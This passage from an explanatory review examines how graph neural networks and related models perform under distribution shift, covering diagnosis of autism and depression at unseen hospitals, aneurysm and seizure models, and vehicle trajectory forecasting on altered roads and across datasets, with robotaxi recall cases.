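Nearly all of the fall came from the questionnaires and was unrelated to brain graphs. Each questionnaire had ten items, and the label was whether the total reached a threshold, four for toddlers and seven for adults, so a model with the answers only had to learn to add them up. In the fourth row, the team also switched from reporting the GNN alone to reporting the best system without leaks, which combined a simpler model with demographic data. The rise in that row therefore doesn't mean that closing a leak improved performance.

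The team then ran a strict leave-one-site-out test, choosing each model's settings without any data from the left-out site. They compared the main GNN, a graph attention network, with a second GNN that learns which brain regions to keep and with several simpler methods, including a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary between two groups. The table gives the ROC-AUC (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5.

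| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on brain connections | 0.679 | 0.644–0.714 |
| GNN that selects regions | 0.675 | 0.640–0.711 |
| Logistic regression on brain connections | 0.667 | 0.632–0.704 |
| Graph attention network | 0.648 | 0.612–0.684 |
| Random forest on brain connections | 0.628 | 0.590–0.664 |
| Model without brain connections (age, sex, IQ, head motion and others) | 0.615 | 0.578–0.652 |

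The SVM classified significantly more people correctly than the graph attention network, although it received only the 23% of connections that became edges. Its lead in AUC could be due to chance, and the second GNN performed almost as well as the SVM. The results therefore give no sign that graphs improve predictions, but they don't show that graphs make predictions worse.

An AUC of 0.648 is too low to be much use for diagnosis. At its standard threshold, the network flagged 77% of participants with autism, but also 58% of those without. In a group like ABIDE, where 46% have autism, being flagged would raise a person's probability of having autism only to about 54%. The network had also memorised much of its training data. In a separate experiment, a network trained on half the participants was about 30 percentage points more accurate on that half than on the other half.

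Results in an earlier blind challenge were better, but they also fell at a new site. Ubaida and colleagues report that the best submissions reached an AUC of about 0.80 on a private test set and 0.72 at an external site that the organisers added after the challenge closed. Competitors never saw the private test set and couldn't tune their models to it, so ordinary leakage is unlikely to explain the drop. Chance may explain some of it, since the best of many entries usually owes part of its lead to luck. The figures cover the top entries regardless of method, so they indicate how hard the task is more than how well GNNs perform.

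### How much results vary between sites

In the strict test, the graph attention network's AUC varied widely between sites, from 0.46 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), slightly worse than guessing, to 0.80 at CMU. But these are the two smallest sites, with 15 and 11 participants. If the true AUC is 0.65, the usual standard error formula gives a margin of about ±0.31 at Caltech, with its five patients and ten controls, and ±0.08 at NYU. At the six sites with at least 50 participants, the network scored between 0.68 and 0.79. Much of the variation between hospitals could therefore be chance, and a test at one small hospital gives very little evidence of how well a model works.

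The site scores average 0.68 when weighted by number of participants, which is higher than the overall 0.648. The overall figure also compares patients at one site with controls at another, so it falls if a network gives people higher scores at some sites. If a hospital's scanner pushed all the scores up, a fixed threshold could wrongly flag many people there, even if the network ranked the hospital's own patients fairly well.

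Ubaida and colleagues also trained on 14 sites and tested once on the three large sites they had set aside. The graph attention network's AUC was 0.706, higher than its overall 0.648, and the SVM again did better, at 0.738. The network's higher AUC is limited evidence that it would work at a new hospital, because the three sites were easier than average. It had already scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on them when the team left them out one at a time. The three sites also belong to the same ABIDE release as the training sites, and the team acknowledges that it still lacks a fully independent cohort.

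### Correcting for age, sex and head motion

Researchers usually try to remove site differences before training. A simple method subtracts the site's average from each connection and divides by the site's standard deviation. For a new hospital, this requires a batch of its scans but not their diagnoses. Ubaida and colleagues compared correcting the test site with its own scans against leaving it uncorrected. The correction raised the random forest's AUC by 0.031 and the SVM's by 0.020, though the SVM's gain could be chance. The graph attention network gained nothing. Using unlabelled scans this way is legitimate if the hospital can collect them first, but it makes for an easier test than diagnosing the first patient from an unfamiliar scanner.

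Site averages also depend on who was in the scanner. Age, sex and head motion all affect connections, and their effects can differ from site to site. In *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a single correction for all sites can then create a false difference between patients and controls. For age, the false difference in one connection is

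(effect of age at the site − shared effect) × (mean age of patients − mean age of controls).

Suppose a connection strengthens by 0.02 per year of age at one hospital, while the shared correction assumes 0.01. If that hospital's patients are on average four years older than its controls, the correction leaves a difference of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 between the groups that comes from age rather than the disorder. A GNN could learn to treat it as a sign of the disorder.

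Their method, CORE, estimates the effects of age, sex and head motion separately at each training site, using a regression that also includes the diagnosis. Without the diagnosis term, the regression might attribute a real difference between patients and controls to age. CORE subtracts the estimated effects and the site's baseline but keeps the difference linked to diagnosis. It then selects connections whose patient–control difference has the same sign at most training sites, and the GNN uses these connections.

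At a new hospital, CORE averages the corrections from the training sites, giving more weight to sites whose corrections agree with the others. It fits nothing on the new hospital's data. It needs a new patient's age, sex and head motion, and basic facts about the scan, but no diagnosis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the average can't remove an offset specific to the new scanner.

CORE was compared with 18 other methods in leave-one-site-out tests. The table shows some of the average AUCs for autism (on ABIDE) and depression (on REST-meta-MDD, a Chinese collection). The figure after ± is the spread across test sites.

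| Method | Type | Autism | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary GNN | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| CORAL | General method for shift | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| IRM | General method for shift | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| GSAT | Graph method for shift | 0.59 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| DiSCO | Graph method for shift | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| BrainOOD | Brain-network method for shift | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
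| CORE | Brain-network method for shift | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for distribution shift in general, or for shift in any kind of graph, don't consistently help. In their results, all six such methods, including IRM, a form of invariant learning, had a lower average AUC than an ordinary GCN on both datasets. Methods built specifically for brain networks did best, but the improvement was small. For autism, CORE's average AUC was 0.04 higher than the GCN's, a difference well within the spread between sites.

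The choice of brain atlas made a larger difference. When the team divided the same brains into 200 regions based on activity instead of 116 based on anatomy, the GCN's AUC for autism fell from 0.62 to 0.50, no better than guessing. CORE lost only 0.01. A hospital that defines the regions with different software could therefore cause a serious shift, even with the same scanner.

*Beyond Site Agreement* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by most of the same team, proposes another method, BRIO. BRIO recalculates each graph from resampled stretches of the same scan to find which patterns remain stable, and gives those patterns more weight when aligning the training sites. It reached an average AUC of 0.68 for autism and 0.69 for depression, with a spread of only 0.04 for each.

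However, scores from the two papers aren't comparable. On a Japanese depression dataset, the GCN scored 0.74 in the CORE paper and 0.65 in the BRIO paper. All 15 baselines that appear in both papers, including the GCN, scored about 0.085 lower in the BRIO paper, with almost the same spreads. CORE dropped from 0.92 to 0.83. Rerunning the experiments is unlikely to lower every score by the same amount, so the calculation or reporting probably changed. These discrepancies are larger than most of the improvements that either paper reports.

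### Depression across hospitals and countries

A different GNN for depression was, on average, almost as accurate at unfamiliar hospitals. In *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduce EH-BrainGNN, which learns which connections to keep and makes its prediction from that smaller graph. They used scans of 828 patients and 776 healthy people from 17 Chinese sites. The model was 74% accurate with a random split and averaged 73% in the leave-one-site-out test, where accuracy ranged from 63% to 88% across sites.

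Simpler methods lost more accuracy. The better of two SVMs fell from 69% to 65%, and a random forest fell from 67% to 59%. The site-by-site comparison includes no other GNNs, so we can't tell whether the graph made the difference. CORE was only 64% accurate in its own test on the same collection. The two teams may have selected different participants, but a nine-point gap is large compared with the improvements such papers usually report.

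Zheng and colleagues guarded against one of the leaks in the autism system by fitting their site correction on training sites only. They used ComBat, which estimates a shift and a scale for each site while accounting for age, sex, education and head motion. An unseen hospital has no estimated shift or scale, and they don't report what values they used instead. This makes the result harder to reproduce and leaves it unclear how a new hospital would apply the correction.

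The team also trained the model on the Chinese data and tested it at four sites in Japan, where accuracy ranged from 66% to 74%. This was a harder test because the country and scanners were different and the participants were older. But the site with 74% accuracy had an AUC of only 0.62. Judging by the other scores reported for that site, roughly three quarters of its participants belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have been about as accurate.

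### When each patient is a node

The highest leave-one-site-out results for autism come from population graphs, in which each node is a person and edges join people with similar characteristics. In *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification*, Rahman, Shojaee-Mend and Hatamikia (2026) linked people by age, sex and scanning site, and gave each node features from functional and structural scans. They report an average accuracy of 82.0% for 871 people in ABIDE, from the same 17 sites as the leakage benchmark. The graph attention network in that benchmark had a balanced accuracy of 60%.

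The two studies disagree most at some of the small and medium-sized sites. AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but when one is close to chance, the other is unlikely to be near 90%.

| Test site | Participants | AUC of graph attention network (Ubaida and colleagues) | Accuracy of population graph (Rahman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 172 | 0.71 | 91.9% |
| University of Michigan | 120 | 0.71 | 78.3% |
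| Munich | 46 | 0.56 | 87.0% |
| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 33 | 0.51 | 63.6% |
| Stanford | 25 | 0.57 | 92.0% |
| Caltech | 15 | 0.46 | 86.7% |

Rahman and colleagues also used structural scans and links between people, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Their accuracy was already 77.4% with functional scans alone and a random split. They selected features using only the training data, which prevents one common leak. However, they don't mention using a separate group of participants to choose the network's settings, and choosing settings by test score was one of the leaks in the audited system. Without an independent rerun, it is impossible to tell whether the method found something that others missed or the test was easier than it appears.

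In another population-graph study, *Information bottleneck-guided heterogeneous graph Learning for interpretable neurodevelopmental Disorder diagnosis*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 80.0% accuracy at unseen sites, slightly more than the 78.6% they found with a random split. They say they used the same 871 people, but some of the site scores are impossible for that sample. They report 87.5% accuracy at CMU, but with 11 participants the closest possible scores are 81.8% and 90.9%. The CMU scores fit a group of 24, and the Caltech scores fit a group of 38 instead of 15. The test may have included people whom the quality checks were supposed to exclude. That wouldn't necessarily inflate the accuracy, but the result doesn't describe the sample in the paper.

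In a population graph, a new patient's prediction depends on links to other people, so a hospital needs access to the reference graph, or at least to its stored representations. If the links depend partly on site, patients from a new hospital have no earlier patients from the same site to connect to.

### Aneurysms and seizures

Outside psychiatry and autism research, studies at new sites are scarcer. Graph models have also been applied to brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may burst. The surface of an aneurysm can be treated as a graph, with points as nodes and edges between neighbouring points. Arend, Peroni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies of such models in *Graph and Geometric Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Geometry and Hemodynamics*. Some of the networks they reviewed use sets of points without edges, so not all of the review's figures describe GNNs.

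Seven studies predicted clinical outcomes, using 1,965 aneurysms for development. On their own data, the models that used aneurysm shape had AUCs between 0.795 and 0.97. Only two of the 12 studies included external validation, on a total of 81 aneurysms. In one external test, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. That is almost no better than established risk scores, which typically reach about 0.70 using mostly an aneurysm's size and location and a few facts about the patient. The 0.71 is very uncertain, though, because even if that test had included all 81 aneurysms, with half of them ruptured, the margin of error would be about ±0.11.

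The clinical question is also harder than most of these tests. Five of the seven studies distinguished ruptured aneurysms from intact ones, but a doctor needs to know which intact aneurysm will rupture later. A rupture may also change the aneurysm's shape, which the model uses.

Other models in the review estimate blood flow, replacing simulations that take hours. One model's error rose from 4.1% to 19.1% on anatomy taken from patients. Simulating the same artery can in principle reveal such an error, but a wrong forecast of rupture may go unnoticed for years.

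One epilepsy study involved a much larger change of equipment. In *Physics-informed graph neural networks for robust cross-patient epileptic seizure prediction*, Amiri, Nedaei and Makkiabadi (2026) built graphs from the brain's electrical activity. The nodes were recording channels, with links between groups of channels whose rhythms stay in step. They trained a network to detect "chimera states", in which some parts of the brain are synchronised while others are not. Earlier work had found these states 15 to 90 minutes before seizures.

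The network detected chimera states, a warning sign of seizures, with 84.7% accuracy in scalp recordings from 22 mostly young patients, and with 79.8% accuracy when tested across patients. Without retraining, it was 71.3% accurate on recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 16 adults. These figures don't measure how well it predicts seizures themselves. Both the type of electrode and the age of the patients changed, so the test can't separate their effects. The accuracy is fairly good after such a large change, but 16 patients are too few to establish how the network would do elsewhere.

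### Why some drops are larger than others

| Task | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, EH-BrainGNN | Random split to unseen Chinese sites | 74% accuracy | 73% |
| Autism, blind challenge | Private test set to a later external site | AUC of about 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Aneurysm status or outcome | Development data to an external cohort | AUC of 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Chimera states | Scalp recordings to electrodes inside adult skulls | 84.7% accuracy | 71.3% |

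One plausible reason for the differences is that the measurements changed more in some studies than in others. In the depression study, every site used the same kind of scan, and the team processed all the data with the same software. The seizure network had to process data from a different instrument. However, no study in the table varies the size of the shift while holding everything else constant, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

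The size of a drop also depends on the starting score. If leakage or a lucky choice of model inflated that score, part of the drop comes from the inflation rather than the change of hospital. A drop can also be small because the model never worked well. An autism model with an AUC of 0.65 can lose only 0.15 before it does no better than chance. The score at the new site is therefore more informative than the drop, especially alongside the score of a simple method on the same patients.

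Small samples make both figures unreliable. Ubaida and colleagues cite earlier work which found that thousands of participants are needed to link brain-wide measurements to behaviour reliably. ABIDE has fewer than 900, divided among 17 sites. With so few people, a flexible network can easily find patterns that don't hold for anyone else, as the memorisation result suggests. Ubaida and colleagues recommend larger and better-matched sets of scans over new network designs, which seems sensible given how little the designs have changed the results.

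Most of these tests were also run by teams proposing their own method, who have more reason to tune their own model carefully than to tune its competitors. On ABIDE, the ordinary GNNs used as baselines in the CORE paper had AUCs of roughly 0.58 to 0.62, while the population-graph studies report accuracies of 80% or more for their own designs. Ubaida and colleagues were not proposing a new architecture, though they did set out to demonstrate leakage. They released their code, models and predictions, so others can check the result.

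Even the strict tests are probably easier than clinical use. Researchers exclude poor scans, but clinics still have to diagnose patients who moved during the scan. Models tested on ABIDE distinguish people with autism from typically developing volunteers, whereas in a clinic they would have to distinguish autism from other conditions that bring people to a specialist. These conditions may affect the same brain connections.

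### Clinical use

None of the brain-scan studies reports a model in routine clinical use. Ubaida and colleagues describe their work as a research benchmark and conclude that none of their models is accurate enough to support diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow new patients, to test whether the types of depression their model identifies are relevant to treatment. Arend and colleagues judge only one of 12 aneurysm studies to have clinical utility.

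These studies cover a few conditions, so they don't show whether a regulator has authorised a GNN-based diagnostic device for some other purpose. Authorisation alone wouldn't show that a model works at a new hospital. Showing that would require results from sites the developers had never used, with enough patients at each to tell a real failure from chance.

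## Do driving models predict correctly on unfamiliar roads?

Road shapes and driving habits differ between cities, so a driving model in a new city faces much the same problem as a diagnostic model at a new hospital. Researchers have studied this mainly in motion forecasting, the task of predicting where other road users will go in the next few seconds. LaneGCN, the graph model from the first section, predicted that a vehicle would leave the road in about 1% of recorded scenes. After researchers added bends to the road ahead, it made that prediction in 66% of scenes. Newer models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, but most of them are transformers, so their results are weaker evidence about GNNs.

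### From a map to a graph

A forecasting model receives a detailed map and the recent positions of nearby road users. In the Argoverse benchmark, it uses two seconds of history to predict the next three seconds of one chosen vehicle's path. A car approaching a junction might turn or go straight on, so most models output several possible paths, usually six, often with a probability for each. A common score is the final-position error, the distance between the vehicle's actual final position and the nearest of the six predicted endpoints. This score is lenient, because a model does well if one path ends near the right place, even if the other five are implausible.

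Earlier models drew the map and the traffic as an image from above and processed it with a convolutional network. *VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Waymo and Google, replaced the image with a graph. The model cuts every lane boundary, crosswalk and road user's past track into short arrows. Each arrow is a node whose features include its start and end points and details such as the speed limit. Arrows on the same line first exchange messages, and the network merges them into one representation of the whole line. All the lines, whether they represent lanes or road users, then exchange messages with one another. VectorNet matched or beat an image-based model on Argoverse and on Waymo's own data, with over 70% fewer parameters.

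LaneGCN, from the same year, follows the map's own connections instead of linking everything to everything. One layer combines its four adjacency matrices like this:

Y = XW₀ + A_pre XW_pre + A_suc XW_suc + A_left XW_left + A_right XW_right

X and Y are the segments' representations before and after the layer, and "pre" and "suc" mark the segments behind and ahead. Each matrix A has its own learned weights W, so the network can treat the segment ahead differently from the one in the next lane. Because a fast car crosses many segments in three seconds, Liang and colleagues added direct links to segments 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead and behind.

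### Why attention is a kind of message passing

Leading forecasting models now use transformers, the architecture behind large language models. For example, Waymo's *Wayformer*, by Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, relies entirely on attention and achieved state-of-the-art results on the Argoverse and Waymo benchmarks.

Attention is itself a form of message passing. For each road user, the network computes a score for every element of the scene. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the road user's new representation is the weighted average of the elements' messages. VectorNet's second stage already works this way. Its formula is

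softmax(P_Q P_Kᵀ) P_V

where P_Q, P_K and P_V are three learned transformations of the line representations. The product of the first two gives the scores, and P_V holds the messages. An attention layer is therefore like a GNN layer on a graph in which every node has a link to every other, except that the network works out the strength of each link afresh for every scene.

Attention can make a transformer sensitive to the number of road users, as some GNNs are. Suppose a car's attention score is 2 for a cyclist ahead and 0 for a parked van. Softmax gives the cyclist a weight of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. If 20 more parked vehicles also score 0, the cyclist's weight falls to 26%. Training can reduce this effect by teaching the model to give irrelevant vehicles much lower scores, but the model may not do so reliably in scenes unlike its training data.

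Tests of transformers are therefore relevant to graph models, but they don't cover LaneGCN's fixed lane connections, which one might expect to help on an unfamiliar road.

### What happens when the road bends

Argoverse covers 290 kilometres of lanes in parts of Pittsburgh and Miami. To find out whether models trained there could handle other road shapes, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took recorded scenes and bent the road, starting five metres ahead of the vehicle. They left the road behind that point unchanged. A map point x metres ahead moved sideways by f(x − 5), where f had one of three shapes:

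- In a smooth turn, the road curves to one side and then runs straight in its new direction.
- In a double turn, an opposite bend follows, after which the road runs parallel to its old course.
- In a ripple road, the lane swings from side to side in a cosine wave.

One of their smooth turns follows f(u) = 0.002u³ for the first ten metres, by which point the road has shifted two metres sideways and turned 31°. Extending the old path of a car travelling at nine metres per second would put it 27 metres ahead after three seconds. The lane at that distance is about nine metres to the side, so the prediction would probably be off the road.

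The team also made sure that a human could drive the altered roads. The highest safe speed on a bend is √(μgR), where μ is the friction between tyres and road (they used 0.7), g is gravity and R is the tightest radius. For the turn above, R is about 13 metres and the limit is about 9.3 metres per second. If the recorded vehicle was going faster than the limit, they slowed its history to match. As a further check, they ran a classical planner-based predictor, which follows the centre of the lane within the physical limits of a car.

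For each model and scene, Bahari and colleagues tried 60 alterations and kept the one that produced the most off-road points. They report a soft rate, which is the average share of predicted points that are off the road, and a hard rate, which is the share of scenes with at least one such point. In a supplement, they also removed trivial scenes, such as those with a stationary vehicle, where failure is nearly impossible.

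| Predictor | Recorded scenes (soft / hard) | Altered scenes | Altered scenes, trivial ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0% / 1% | 23% / 66% | 37% / 81% |
| WIMP (attention and an interaction graph) | 0% / 1% | 22% / 63% | 31% / 82% |
| DATF (generative model without a lane graph) | 1% / 2% | 43% / 82% | 51% / 99% |
| Classical planner-based predictor | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The classical predictor's perfect score confirms that the altered roads were drivable. DATF did worst, so the weakness isn't limited to graph models. The comparison even favoured DATF and WIMP, because the team scored each of these models on its predicted path closest to the true one, but scored LaneGCN on its most probable path.

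The hard rate means that for 81% of non-trivial scenes, the team found at least one drivable alteration that made LaneGCN fail. Since they chose the worst of 60 versions, LaneGCN would presumably fail much less often on a random road in another city.

LaneGCN also fails on some real roads. Bahari and colleagues took 20,000 random map squares, 200 metres on a side, from each of four places: New York, Paris, Hong Kong and one they call New Mexico, though the coordinates they give for it are in Mexico City. For each altered scene, they retrieved the ten most similar real roads and ran LaneGCN on them. It predicted off-road paths in all four places, but its predictions stayed on the road at other locations, and the team doesn't report how often it failed. The roads came from a public street map without recorded traffic, so the tests can't have used the paths of real drivers on those streets.

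### Why the models left the road

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the models mostly extend a vehicle's past motion and make little use of the map. In most training scenes, the last two seconds of motion are enough to predict the next three, because a car on a straight road usually keeps going straight and a car mid-turn usually finishes it. The altered scenes remove this clue by placing a bend where the vehicle hasn't yet started to turn.

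This is a covariate shift, as defined in the first section, because the right path for a given map and history hasn't changed. But for a model that relies only on history, it acts like a concept shift, because a turn now follows the same straight history.

Training on altered scenes helped somewhat. After ten more passes through a mixture of original and altered data, LaneGCN's rates fell from 23% / 66% to 14% / 46%, with no loss of accuracy on the recorded scenes. But the new training scenes had the same three kinds of bend as the test, so the improvement might not carry over to other road layouts.

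Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on Track*, tested the explanation more directly. They retrained LaneGCN with the vehicle's history hidden in half of the training examples, and then with no history at all. In double turns, the ordinary LaneGCN put 64% of its probability on off-road paths. Hiding the history half the time reduced this to 60%, but removing it entirely raised it to 69%. If reliance on history were the whole problem, the model trained without it should have learned to follow the map. Both retrained models still had some information about past motion, because their coordinates point in the direction the vehicle is facing. Even so, the result suggests that LaneGCN had not learned to follow unfamiliar bends, with or without the vehicle's history.

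### Coordinates that follow the lane

Hallgarten and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Tübingen, got much better results by changing the coordinates. Forecasting models usually measure positions forwards and sideways from the vehicle, but the researchers used Frenet coordinates, which measure distance along the centre of a lane and distance to the side of it. In the earlier smooth turn, the point 27 metres ahead and nine metres to the side becomes about 29 metres along the lane and zero metres to the side. A model that predicts straight-ahead motion in these coordinates therefore predicts that the vehicle will follow the lane.

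The wrapper leaves the network's architecture unchanged but retrains it on data in the new coordinates. To make a forecast, the wrapper finds every sequence of lanes the vehicle could take, splitting at each fork. It converts the scene into the coordinates of each sequence, runs the network on each version and converts the predicted paths back. It then discards near-duplicates and keeps six paths.

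The team tested the wrapper on LaneGCN and MultiPath++, another leading model, using the three kinds of bend from Bahari and colleagues. They measured the total probability that each model assigned to paths that leave the road.

| Measure | LaneGCN | LaneGCN with Frenet | MultiPath++ | MultiPath++ with Frenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road probability, recorded scenes | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
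| Off-road probability, single turn | 38.2% | 3.1% | 65.5% | 3.6% |
| Off-road probability, double turn | 63.9% | 3.5% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Off-road probability, ripple road | 61.2% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 3.5% |
| Final-position error, recorded scenes | 1.08 m | 1.23 m | 1.40 m | 1.47 m |
| Most probable path ends over 2 m away, recorded scenes | 48.7% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 59.8% |

Off-road probability fell by more than 90% in every altered setting. However, final-position error on ordinary scenes rose by 15% for LaneGCN and 5% for MultiPath++, and computing time also increased somewhat. The trade-off seems worthwhile if unusual bends are common where the car will drive, but not if they are very rare.

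A predicted path can stay on the road and still be wrong. In double turns, LaneGCN's most probable path ended more than two metres from the target in 70% of scenes with the wrapper, down from 94% without it. These figures are approximate because nobody drove the altered roads, so the team made the targets by bending recorded paths.

The wrapper works because it builds in the assumption that vehicles follow lanes. A simple predictor with the same assumption and fixed rates of acceleration produced paths that almost never left the altered roads, but its final-position error on recorded scenes was 3.7 metres. Liang and colleagues had criticised older map-based predictors for missing rare and illegal manoeuvres, which can be dangerous. The Frenet models are more flexible than those predictors and sometimes correctly predicted a path away from the reference lane. But the altered scenes contain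 only vehicles that follow the road, so they don't test how the wrapper handles vehicles that don't.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Testing a model on altered roads isolates one kind of change, whereas testing it on a different dataset changes many things at once, including the cities, sensors, map format and rules for choosing scenes. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three models on Waymo's Open Motion dataset and tested them on Argoverse 2, a newer version of Argoverse. They also did the reverse. They first converted both datasets to a common format, in which models predict the next 4.1 seconds from five seconds of history.

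Two of the models, QCNet and Forecast-MAE (FMAE), were leading attention-based designs. The third was the team's own EP, a much smaller model that describes paths as polynomials instead of lists of points, which forces its predictions to be smooth. The table gives final-position errors in metres. The EP results are for the version that transferred best.

| Model | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 |
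|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| FMAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| EP | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.92 |

The last column helps to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test scenes. On Argoverse 2, QCNet's and FMAE's errors were each about 73% larger after training on Waymo data than after training on Argoverse 2. EP's were only 30% larger. But EP was less accurate without the shift, and with it was only about as accurate as QCNet on this measure. QCNet may also have been at a disadvantage, since memory limits forced the team to restrict it to the 50 road users and 80 map elements closest to the recording car.

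More training data didn't solve the problem. The Waymo training set had about 472,000 scenes, more than twice as many as Argoverse 2, yet QCNet and EP transferred worse from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons, which their experiment can't separate. Waymo's organisers chose scenes with difficult manoeuvres, but extending the history from 1.1 to five seconds may have moved many of those manoeuvres into the model's input, which would have made the training task too easy. Waymo's data are also less noisy, so the models may not have learned to cope with noise.

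In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They also trained a separate GNN to summarise scenes as vectors, and measured how poorly the vectors from the training dataset covered those from the test dataset. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the error after transfer, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order.

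The distance was also useful for choosing training data. When Westny and colleagues picked the closest dataset for each test, the average error was 21% higher than with the best possible choice, compared with 243% higher when they picked the largest dataset. However, their datasets range from pedestrians outside a hotel to cars on German motorways, and telling which of these will transfer badly is probably easier than predicting how well a model will do in another city.

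### Crowded scenes, risky scenes and new layouts

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divided about 45,000 scenes, all from Waymo's dataset, in three ways to create three shifts. It tested four transformers and no GNN. The baseline was a naive model that received only the target vehicle's past motion. The table shows the change in final-position error between the validation scenes, which resemble the training data, and the test scenes.

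| Shift | Naive model | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | +1% | −1% | +1% | +1% | 0% | +1% |
| Many background road users | +12% | +27% | +23% | +21% | +21% | +21% |
| High safety relevance | +3% | +21% | +8% | +11% | +11% | +11% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | −5% | +37% | +17% | +8% | +8% | +13% |

Human annotators had marked which road users affected the self-driving car's behaviour. For the background test, Navarro and colleagues held out the 15% of scenes with the most road users who did not affect it, then deleted those road users before testing. An appendix describes the test scenes as densely populated, but that is true only before the deletion. The result therefore shows how removing irrelevant traffic affects the model's predictions, which ideally would not change. In the earlier attention example,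 deleting the 20 extra parked vehicles would raise the cyclist's weight from 26% back to 88%, which could alter the forecast.

Part of the 21% increase must come from the held-out scenes being harder to begin with. The naive model's error rose by 12%, even though it receives no information about other road users and deleting them can't affect it. The transformers' errors rose by 21% to 27%, so perhaps half of the increase comes from harder scenes and the rest from the missing traffic.

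The layout test gives clearer evidence of a problem with unfamiliar roads. Most training scenes had complicated junctions, while the test scenes were mainly long, straight corridors. The corridors were slightly easier for the naive model, but all four transformers did worse on them, so a simpler road can evidently still be difficult for a model trained on few roads like it.

The safety test held out the scenes where other road users were most likely to get in the car's way. Final-position error rose by only 11% on average, but the collision rate rose by 26%. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path passes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. Three of the four transformers had a higher collision rate than the naive model, though their final positions were far more accurate. AutoBot's collision rate had the largest relative increase, 45%, but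 was still by far the lowest at 3.2%. The team trained each model only once per shift, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

None of the studies reviewed here compares a GNN with a transformer under the same natural shift. The closest is the comparison on bent roads, where every model failed often, with or without a lane graph.

### Prediction failures in robotaxis

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, Waymo describes two collisions involving its driverless cars in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second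 Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo told NHTSA that its software may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion, and it updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. Waymo has published research on both a GNN and transformers, but the architecture of the predictor in those cars is not public. The collisions are therefore evidence of a prediction failure in a rare scene, but not necessarily of a GNN failure. They also show that errors in a fleet aren't independent, because every car runs the same software and is likely to make the same mistake in the same scene.

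Later recalls have also involved prediction. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, another driverless car company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* that above 40 miles per hour its vehicle might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour. According to NHTSA, the problem could arise when the other vehicle slowly approached from the side and stopped. The shift detectors in a later section are meant to catch this kind of false confidence.

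Waymo's recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 followed a change in the software rather than in the roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. This began after a release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The software wrongly determined that the cars were blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved them out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It finished updating the fleet on 17 November, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made software updates.

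Three recalls from 2026 also involved unusual scenes, but the faults lay in recognising a hazard or choosing a response to it, and the companies did not blame forecasts of other road users' motion. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that they might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

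## What is known about graph models in criminal justice?

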